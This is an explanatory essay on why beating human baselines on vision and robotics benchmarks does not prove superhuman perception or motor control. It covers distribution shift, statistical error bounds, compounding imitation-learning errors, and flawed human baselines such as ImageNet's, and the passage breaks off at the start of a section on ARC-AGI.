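# Why superhuman benchmark scores do not establish superhuman perception or motor control

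## What it means to beat people on a benchmark

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks include a human baseline, which is people's score on the same tasks under stated conditions. A system is called superhuman on a benchmark when it scores above that baseline, so the word means little unless one knows which people took the test and how. Learned systems have beaten human baselines on tests of image and speech recognition and in video games, and robots have beaten people in drone races and at table tennis.

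*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that "superhuman" commonly means that a model has exceeded average human accuracy on one set of questions. Someone who hears that a machine has superhuman vision will infer much more than that. Getting from the benchmark result to the broader claim takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

### How a learned system gets its score

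A modern system learns to tell a dog from a cat from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. Developers collect examples, such as labelled photographs, and split them at random into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs match the labels in the training set. The developers then run the system on the test photographs, without their labels, and count the right answers. They keep the test photographs out of training because a system that had merely stored its training photographs would score perfectly on those but fail on new ones.

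*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, and the field considers MNIST more or less solved, but this does not establish that reading handwriting is solved.

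Benchmarks were adopted to keep grand claims about AI in check. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, and in the following decades DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded many projects with similarly ambitious promises. In the late 1980s it turned to narrow problems with public training data and unseen test data, so that it could at least tell whether anything had improved. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers now use scores on particular datasets to support the claims to generality that benchmarks were supposed to restrain.

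Games and robots need a different procedure. Developers typically let the system act, often in a simulator, and reward it for points, speed or success. This trains a policy, the rule that turns what the system senses into actions. A household thermostat also has a policy, written by a person, which switches on the heating below 19 degrees. A racing drone's policy turns sensor readings into flight commands, using a great many learned numbers instead of a single threshold.

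### Seeing, moving, and the mix of cases

Perception here means recovering what is in the world from sensor data. The vision scientist David Marr gave the classic definition of vision as finding out from images what is present and where. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, computer vision pursued roughly that goal from the 1960s to the 1980s by trying to build an accurate three-dimensional model of the surroundings. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* points out that people also see how things relate, for example that the fruit is in the bowl and the bowl rests on a surface. By either standard, a test that requires one label per photograph checks only whether a system can identify some of what is present, not whether it can tell where things are.

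Motor control means choosing movements that reach a goal. *Embodied sensorimotor control* uses the example of reaching for a cup of coffee. The goal is simple, but the nervous system has to set the activation of every relevant muscle, and infinitely many hand paths would end at the cup. Theorists model the choice with a cost function, a formula that scores each possible movement for success and for things like effort. Many robot tests record only whether the hand reached its target, so two robots with the same success rate may differ greatly in how much force they use or in what happens when somebody nudges the cup.

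Much of the argument about scores depends on the distribution, meaning the mix of cases a system meets and how often each occurs. A commuter's distribution is the streets, traffic and weather of one town, with snow perhaps two days a year. Moving to a mountain village in January would be a distribution shift, a change between the mix in training and the mix met later. Cases from the training mix are called in-distribution, and cases from a different mix are called out-of-distribution.

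*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets built around such shifts, distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the new cases come from a place the system never saw, as when a hospital uses a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from other hospitals. In the second, the places are familiar but their proportions change. One of the paper's models, which classifies land use from satellite images, was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of images from Africa, though its training set included both. The same researchers found no appreciable drop in object recognition for self-driving cars across different locations, and they left that dataset out for this reason. WILDS is therefore poor evidence of how often shifts reduce performance, though it is good evidence that they can.

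A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not what the designers meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had appeared to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

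In a small artificial example, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned to go by position instead of shape. A network using either rule would have scored perfectly on any test set with the original layout, however many pictures it contained.

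The last term is transfer, which means that a gain on one test also appears on a different test or in practical use. Someone who practises with a typing tutor shows transfer if they also get faster at writing office letters, not just at the tutor's own exercises.

### Four claims inside one

Suppose a system beats people on some benchmark B, and somebody concludes that it has superhuman perception, or superhuman motor control. The conclusion depends on four claims:

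1. The score is accurate.
2. The human comparison is fair.
3. The result holds on new cases of the same task.
4. The task stands for the general ability.

Each can fail while the other three are in good order, and later sections test them one by one.

The score may be wrong because test items leaked into the training data. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This strongly suggests that the earlier questions were in that data.

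A model's score can be accurate even if the human baseline it is compared with is poor. The people tested may have been hurried or unfamiliar with the list of permitted answers, or there may have been very few of them, which is a concern with the human score on ImageNet, the best-known image test. In contests between people and robots, a fair comparison also depends on what each side can sense and how quickly it can react.

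Even if both of those are true, the advantage may disappear on a new batch of photographs from different cameras. If it holds on every new batch, the system labels photographs better than any person, but it may still be unable to tell how far away a dog is or whether the dog is about to run into the road.

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference in a similar way. In their terms, "generalization" goes from the test score to the expected score on more data of the same kind, "extrapolation" from there to other benchmarks, and "conceptualization" from benchmarks to the task in the abstract. They include no step for comparing models with people, because they are concerned with progress among models. Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, since the failure of one may be enough to make the whole inference fail.

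Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that studies can each be sound and still not support a conclusion when combined. One study might show that a classifier keeps its accuracy on new photographs, and another that people who do well on photograph tests are also good at spotting hazards from a moving car. Both could be correct, but together they would imply nothing about the classifier as a driver, because the relationship between photograph tests and hazard spotting was measured in people. Using the phrase "visual recognition" for both hides this gap. Reynolds proposes an audit that records each study's object, population, conditions, outcome and period, then checks whether what one study establishes matches what the next one starts from.

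The further a conclusion goes beyond what a benchmark measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, compare two conclusions from a high score on olympiad mathematics problems: that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra, and that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning. The first needs modest support and the second a great deal. Likewise, the claim that a system will correctly label more photographs like those in the test needs much less evidence than the claim that it sees better than people do.

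### Benchmarks and their names

People often assume, without argument, that a task stands for a general ability because the benchmark is named after that ability. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has challenged this assumption for years. In 2024 *Nature* ran a headline announcing that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, among them image classification and reading comprehension. Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* by repeating what she called a mantra, that surpassing people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as surpassing them at the ability.

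*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) traces the argument to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who gave their routines names like "UNDERSTAND". He called such names wishful mnemonics and proposed that a researcher rename the routine "G0034" and see whether the claim of understanding still looked convincing. Mitchell applies the same criticism to benchmarks, which are named for what their makers hope they test.

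The ImageNet challenge is much narrower than its creators' ambition to map the entire world of objects. Systems assign photographs from the web to 1,000 classes, about 90 of which are dog breeds that the organisers added to make the task harder. A system may offer five labels, and its answer counts as right if the official label is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", for which the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan earn full marks, while a list of similar breeds and plausible street objects earns nothing. These features don't make ImageNet a bad test, but they do make it a specific one. Raji and colleagues hold that the same is true of every dataset, because each is finite and tied to the context of its collection, so no dataset could represent vision in general.

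Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what its makers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes some of the usual checks. The test should cover the important aspects of the ability, and its results should correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or had no definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) ran the correlation check on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests labeled with the same concept often ranked models quite differently. In some cases, a shared format, such as the type of score, predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. These findings come mostly from tests of language models, so the percentages may not apply to vision or robotics.

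The names probably mislead more when the ability is seeing or moving. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it was easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level but hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Machines have improved a lot since he wrote, but his explanation still applies. People are so practised at seeing and moving that they do not notice what these abilities involve, so they can easily miss what a test of them leaves out.

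### Why a score is still evidence

Benchmarks are still useful, as the record of ImageNet shows, and Raji and colleagues explicitly say they do not deny this. The best reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers adopted some now-standard training techniques because they lowered that rate, and the gains carried over to other data. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a comparison of 16 ImageNet models on other image tasks, where the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. They also cite a test of six influential learning methods on ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet, where the methods brought similar improvements. Salaudeen and colleagues, though wary of benchmarks, accept that methods that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new and real-world tasks too.

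Broader statistics show the same pattern. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers 17 benchmarks and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The median is 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* concludes that one general dimension dominates the scores. Some of this agreement is to be expected, as Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

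Accuracy alone can also understate how well a model reasons. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes giving AI models images of puzzles made of coloured grids. The models did badly, but in some cases they stated the intended rule correctly and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the grid's dimensions.

The case for taking benchmark gains seriously is good, but most of it concerns how models rank against each other, while "superhuman" compares models with people. Suppose two classifiers score 90% and 95% on an old test where people score 94%. The classifiers drop to 79% and 84% on new photographs, and people drop to 93%. The better classifier still leads the other by five points, so the old test was a good basis for choosing between them. But that classifier has gone from one point ahead of people to nine points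 behind them.

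## What a test score can prove in theory

The better classifier in that example fell behind people even though its first score was valid. Statistical theory allows for this because its strong guarantees apply only to new cases of the same kind as those in the test. It guarantees very little about how a system will do on other kinds of cases, and even less about a robot, because a robot's actions determine which cases it meets.

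### How precise a score is

A test set is a sample. A classifier that labels 9,500 of 10,000 photographs correctly has a measured accuracy of 95%. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right over the whole distribution from which the photographs came, and nobody can observe that directly. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For n independent cases, each scored as right or wrong, the probability that they differ by ε or more is at most

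2 × e^(−2nε²)

If we set this equal to δ, the risk of error we accept, and solve for ε, we get a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. For a risk of 5%, the margin is about 1.358/√n, the form that *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.36 percentage points, so the classifier's true accuracy lies between about 93.6% and 96.4%, with 95% confidence. With 100 cases, the margin would be 13.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

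This result is strong because it holds for any classifier and any distribution. It is also conservative, and when errors are very rare, the textbook's sharper bound is much tighter. For example, the best methods misread about 0.13% of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. Hoeffding's inequality would put the true error below 1.35%, and the sharper bound would put it below 0.28%.

Both figures assume that nobody chose the method for its score on those same digits, and that assumption hardly holds for a record on a famous benchmark. If researchers test a thousand models, all fixed in advance, on the same 10,000 cases, the margin that covers all of them grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points. This is still modest, but the calculation no longer applies once developers adjust their models in response to the scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes critics' worry that researchers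 overfit to a benchmark over time, which skews its scores, especially in comparisons between humans and machines. Nobody tunes the people to the test set in the same way. Researchers have since measured the effect by collecting new test images for old benchmarks.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 photographs are frames from 100 video clips, and a classifier that gets one frame of a clip right gets them all right. The test then contains 100 independent cases, and the margin is 13.6 points again. A similar problem affects cross-validation, in which researchers split their data into parts, or folds, and test on each in turn after training on the others. The training sets overlap, so the results from different folds are not independent. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) shows that using more folds need not add evidence.

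The guarantee from a test score covers only average performance on cases from the same distribution as the test set.

### When the mix changes

Suppose a model and a group of people name road signs in photographs. Most of the photographs show clear weather and a few show snow. In clear weather the model is right 97% of the time and people 95%. In snow the model is right only 40% of the time and people 92%. (The figures are invented.)

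Suppose a model is right on 97% of photographs without snow and 40% of photographs with snow, while people are right on 95% and 92%. If 2% of the test photographs show snow, the model's overall accuracy is 0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 40, or 95.9%, and people's is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 92, or 94.9%. The model's developers could truthfully announce a superhuman score. If 20% of the photographs show snow, the same model gets 0.80 × 97 + 0.20 × 40, or 85.6%, and the same people get 94.4%.

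| Share of snow pictures | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| 3.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 85.6% | 94.4% |

The model leads by 2 points in clear weather and trails by 52 in snow, so the two sides are level when snow pictures make up 2/(2 + 52), or 3.7%, of the test, and the model falls behind above that share. In general, a lead of a points on common cases and a deficit of b points on rare ones cancel when the rare share is a/(a + b). The smaller the lead and the larger the deficit, the less the mix has to change to reverse the ranking. Leads over human baselines are often small, which makes them easier to reverse in this way.

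Even with a large test set, the overall score does not reveal the weakness in snow, because 95.9% is the correct accuracy for a mix with 2% snow. Scoring the snow photographs separately can reveal it. A test of 10,000 photographs would include about 200 of them, enough to measure accuracy in snow to within 9.6 points, so a deficit of 52 points would be obvious. If only one photograph in a thousand showed snow, the test would include about ten, and the margin of error would be 43 points. The developers would also have to think of checking snow separately.

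By the same arithmetic, a model that beats people in both clear weather and snow also beats them at every mixture of the two. A lead in every subgroup therefore supports a much stronger claim than the same lead on average.

### A bound on error in new conditions

Reweighting works only for kinds of case that the test already contains. For a more general change of distribution, the best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the old setting the source and the new one the target, and they consider some set of rules from which a learning algorithm picks one. For every rule in the set,

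target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how far the source and target distributions differ. Any two rules in the set disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the set can achieve.

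In the target setting, the trained rule can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the source setting. In the source setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms proves the bound.

For the road signs, the share of snow pictures rises by 18 points, from 2% to 20%, so the rate at which any two rules disagree can change by at most that much. If some rule in the set names every sign correctly in both settings, λ is zero, and the model's error can rise from 4.1% to at most 22.1%. Its actual error in the new setting is 14.4%, which is within the bound. But people's error there is 5.6%, so a limit of 22.1% doesn't establish whether the model does better or worse than they do.

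In that example the difference between the settings was known exactly. With real data, the bound rarely gives a usable number. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on classifiers that sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and they say they had much too little data for the bound to be meaningful. The full formula includes an allowance for estimating d from a finite sample. They had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product, and put the flexibility of their rules at 1,601 on the usual scale. With those figures the allowance alone comes to about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1. Computing d is also hard, because finding the pair of rules that differs most is intractable even for simple linear classifiers.

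λ poses a more basic problem because estimating it takes labelled cases from the target setting. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those would not need a classifier from elsewhere. One also cannot assume that λ is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation may fail even when the divergence is zero. For example, two warehouses might photograph identical tins, but one counts any dented tin as damaged and the other counts only tins that leak. The pictures have the same distribution, but no single rule can label them correctly for both warehouses.

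The theory is more useful as a guide to what to check. Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell reviews of one type of product from reviews of another. The more easily it could tell them apart, the worse a sentiment classifier trained on the first type did on the second. This check needs no labels, so a robotics team could run it on benchmark photographs and pictures from its own robot's camera. If the two sets are hard to tell apart, the team has some reason to expect the benchmark score to carry over, provided the same image would have the same correct answer in both settings.

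### Equal scores, different models

Another limitation is that the bound covers every rule in the set at once, so two models with the same source error get the same limit on their target error, even if one would do well in the new setting and the other badly.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that this situation is common. It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure could return many different models with equally good test scores, and compares this to a system with fewer equations than unknowns. If we know only that x + y = 10, then x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 are both solutions, and checking the sum cannot distinguish them. But x − y is 0 for the first solution and 8 for the second.

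The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position was in much the same situation, since nothing in its training pictures favoured shape over position. Its reliance on position must have come from something else, such as the details of the training algorithm or the random numbers training started from.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this directly by training models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes their starting values. The models did equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not. Some compare subgroups, some use data that differs from the training data in a known way, and others alter a single input to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. The models' results varied more on these tests in every application the researchers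 examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

The spread is the important part of the finding. Underspecification predicts that models from the same procedure will differ, whereas the more familiar explanation for failures in new settings, that the training data reward the wrong cue, predicts that they will share a defect. If surgeons have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, for example, a model that uses the ink will score better, so every well-trained model should learn to use it. Because models from the same procedure can differ, a team that stress-tests one model and then retrains it with a new seed has to repeat the stress test, even if the benchmark score stays the same.

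If many models share the top score, some of them may rely on the right features. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could steer training towards those models without losing any accuracy on the original test. In many perception problems, the picture contains enough information to determine the answer.

### Why errors compound in control

A test score can establish different things for a robot than for an image classifier, because a robot's movements affect what its camera sees next, while a classifier's answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph.

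The simplest calculation treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of completing 100 steps in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of language models, relates accuracy per step to the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. Under the same assumptions, a system with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task in half of its runs, and one with 99.9% accuracy does the same for a 693-step task. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial on a leaderboard, makes the feasible task ten times as long. Scores per step can therefore understate progress as well as overstate competence.

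Matters can be worse when a robot learns by imitation. In behaviour cloning, the usual form, developers record an expert doing the task and train a policy to predict the expert's action from each observation. They can then score its predictions on recordings they held back. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows why this differs from scoring a system that labels photographs. The policy's actions affect which situations it meets next, so it can meet situations that are rare in the expert's recordings. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings include few views from the edge of the road. A policy that drifts towards the edge meets views it has hardly seen, makes a larger mistake there, and drifts further. Its own actions have shifted the distribution of views, even though the road and the weather are the same.

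If the policy errs on a fraction ε of the expert's situations and the task lasts T steps, the expected extra loss can reach T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation in which the policy never recovers from its first mistake. The policy makes that mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summed over all t, the expected loss grows with the square of T as long as mistakes are rare. With one mistake per thousand steps, a run of 100 steps loses 4.9 steps on average, and a run of 200 steps loses 18.8, nearly four times as many.

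This is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do behave this way. In continuous control, where a movement can be slightly wrong, the growth can be faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can increase exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. It also finds that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Flawless demonstrations may teach poorly because they never show how to recover from a mistake.

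### When recovery breaks the arithmetic

The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent and that none can be corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, therefore treats the calculation only as a baseline. Without independence, a 99% success rate per step is compatible with almost any success rate for whole runs. Suppose a loose camera ruins every step in one run out of a hundred, and the other runs are perfect. Then 99% of steps succeed and so do 99% of runs. If instead every run of 100 steps contains exactly one error, 99% of steps still succeed, but no run is free of error.

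Recovery from errors can reverse a comparison between a robot and a person. For example, a robot might slip on 1% of steps and never correct itself, while a person slips on 2% but corrects 19 out of 20 slips, leaving one uncorrected per 1,000 steps. The robot would score as superhuman on a benchmark of single steps because it slips half as often. But in a 100-step task that any uncorrected slip would ruin, the robot would succeed 37% of the time and the person 90%.

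Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed that the cost of errors grows more slowly with the length of the task, T, when the expert can recover from them quickly. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can return to a normal situation within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and this bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as the cost of the whole remaining journey, and the bound grows with T² again.

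In this result, ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, not in those the expert brings about. Even when a task allows recovery, the policy may not know how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell therefore proposed a training method called DAgger. The developers let the policy act, ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat. The training data then includes situations that the policy's mistakes lead to, as well as those the expert reaches. But *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a proof that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can question the expert.

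Ordinary imitation training alone does not seem to teach policies to recover reliably from errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to a robot's actions in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether each error grew or shrank. After the disturbance, the robot continued its planned movements in some trials, and the policy replanned in others. Errors clearly shrank in only a few states. Where the trend was clear, growth was common, and replanning seldom turned growth into decline. Many states showed no clear trend, though, and an error can grow for a while without ruining the task.

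All this is a reason to score whole runs on the actual task. Each run then includes whatever drift and recovery the policy produces, and if the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it does to photographs. But runs on a physical robot are slow, so a test can include fewer of them and its estimate is less precise. Fifty runs give a margin of 19 points.

### What the theory leaves open

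These results set upper limits on a system's error. They don't predict that the system will fail, because a system with a high limit may still make no errors. Some shifts do no appreciable harm, as WILDS reports for self-driving cars.

In the road sign example, the benchmark score can't show whether a model would still beat people if snow were more common. The model that is right 97% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in snow scores 95.9% on the benchmark. A second model that is right 95.9% of the time in both conditions would get the same score, so the two can't be told apart from the score alone. If the share of snow pictures rose to 20%, the first model would fall almost nine points behind people, while the second would stay ahead of them.

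By the same mathematics, a person's score on a photograph test does not entail that they can recognise a sign in snow. We believe they can because of other evidence about human sight, most of it from outside any test. For a machine, somebody has to gather comparable evidence, in this case by testing the model on pictures of signs in snow.

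## How human baselines are measured

The road-sign example used an assumed human accuracy of 95% in clear weather. A real human baseline comes from an experiment on particular people, and whether it can be fairly compared with a model's score depends on how the researchers ran the experiment. In the best-known case, ImageNet, the human score that a model later beat came from one person.

### One person and 1,500 photographs

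Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The person chose five categories for each photograph, and the researchers scored the answers by the same rule they used for the models. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't think of the right category, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised. The first practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong.

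The best model at the time was GoogLeNet, which had won the 2014 challenge. It did better than the second person and worse than the first. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) then reported an error of 4.94% and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance on this challenge. The paper used the first person's 5.1% error as the human level.

| People | Human error | Model | Model error |
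|---|---|---|---|
| First person, 1,500 images | 5.1% | GoogLeNet, same images | 6.8% |
| Second person, 258 images | 12.0% | GoogLeNet, same images | 5.8% |
| At least one of the two right, 204 images | 2.4% | GoogLeNet, same images | 4.9% |
| First person, 1,500 images | 5.1% | Microsoft's six models combined, 100,000 images | 4.94% |

The model's lead of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three photographs in 1,500. Hoeffding's inequality is too loose when errors are this rare, so we can use the standard formula for a 95% margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.1 points for p = 0.051 and n = 1,500. The model's lead is about a seventh of that margin, and the first person's error on the full test set could easily have been anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. To shrink the margin to 0.16 points, the person would have had to label about 73,000 photographs, which would take more than 1,200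 hours at one a minute. The 1,500 images may also have been slightly harder than average, since GoogLeNet's error was about 0.1 points higher on them than on the full set.

That margin accounts for chance differences in which photographs the person was given, but not for the choice of person, which mattered far more. The two people's error rates were 6.9 percentage points apart, over forty times the model's lead. If Russakovsky and colleagues had tested only the second person, GoogLeNet would already have counted as superhuman.

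The 4.94% error also came from six models voting together. The best single model had an error of 5.71%, which is worse than the first person's. People can work together too, and on the 204 images that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. This figure overstates how well the pair would do, because it allows up to ten guesses per image and assumes that somebody knows whose answer to trust. But the two made mostly different mistakes, so a real team would probably have done better than either person alone.

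Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision outperforms human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. The categories their system found hardest included letter openers, spotlights and restaurants.

### What the person got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues examined the roughly 76 mistakes the first person made. In 28 cases the person could not tell apart similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog. In another 18 the person did not realise that the right category was on the list, though it was usually obvious once pointed out. These two kinds of mistake make up 60% of the total. Four more came from the example pictures. For instance, a person might rule out "Kelpie" for a brown dog because all 13 example Kelpies had black coats.

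None of the person's errors came from failing to make out a small or thin object, while 22 of GoogLeNet's roughly 102 errors did. Thirteen of the images GoogLeNet got wrong had photo filters on them.

The 18 errors of the second kind were clearly not failures of sight. The 28 mix-ups are harder to classify, because dog breeders see differences that other people miss. But the mix-ups mostly reflect how little the person had studied dogs, whereas the models had trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. If more practice and better examples had removed all 50 of these errors, the person's error rate would have been 1.7%. That guess is optimistic, but Russakovsky and colleagues expected specialist knowledge and more practice to reduce both main kinds of error.

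### What surveys of baselines have found

ImageNet's human test was at least well documented. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Systems had overtaken people on both of these prominent tests, and the best systems beat the published human score on six of the SuperGLUE tasks.

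On almost all of these tasks, people answered only part of the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100, about 3% of the total, and scored 89.0%. The highest score among the five leading systems was 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about 6 points, so the 3.4-point lead could be due to chance.

Researchers also scored people differently from task to task. For most tasks they took the majority answer of several people, for one they averaged individual scores, and for the first version of SQuAD they compared one arbitrary worker's answer with the other workers' answers. Hourly pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 where researchers disclosed it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made people careless, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

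Some of the official answers were wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader loses a point that a system may gain if it has picked up the habits of the people who wrote the answers.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for superhuman language ability or for the opposite. Because they selected benchmarks where systems had already beaten the human baseline, their paper does not establish how common these faults are.

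In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks in which a model answers questions about pictures. Fifty-two reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one paper mentioned a time limit. The researchers stress that these are gaps in the write-ups and that the experiments themselves may have been careful. But the missing details matter, because they found that viewing conditions alone could change human accuracy by as much as 24 points on a single benchmark.

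Human baselines are no more common in language-model testing. *Measuring what Matters* classed 146 papers as presenting a human baseline and 305 as not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and testing conditions they had, and how uncertain the score is. With that information, a reader could repeat the ImageNet calculations above for any benchmark.

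### Superhuman compared with whom

A human baseline depends on who took the test, even when it is perfectly documented. A model that correctly names 90% of birds from photographs might score higher than almost all of the general public and most birdwatchers, but lower than a few ornithologists. People who agree on these scores could still call the model superhuman or subhuman, depending on which group they compare it with.

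Researchers have proposed quite different reference groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. These people would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system, and the result would be the percentage of them it beats. This is more informative than a single average because it distinguishes a system that beats 55% of people from one that beats 99%.

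Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the whole world's population as the baseline. They object that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Nobody can test a representative sample of humanity on every benchmark, so they ask a language model to use the results of tested groups to estimate how everyone would score. So far they have done this only for questions without pictures, so their estimates don't cover perception.

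*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning AI experiments, is at the other extreme. It recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Very few of the baselines discussed above could show, as this one can, that a system has beaten prepared specialists.

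If the baseline is the best of several human scores, it partly reflects luck. Suppose ten people are equally skilled and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 4.6 points above the group's average. A system that takes the test once would be at a disadvantage against that score, but taking it ten times and reporting the best run would give the system the same advantage as the group.

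### The ARC-AGI baselines

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how much can depend on this choice. In the first two, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They test reasoning more than sight, but their human scores are unusually well documented.

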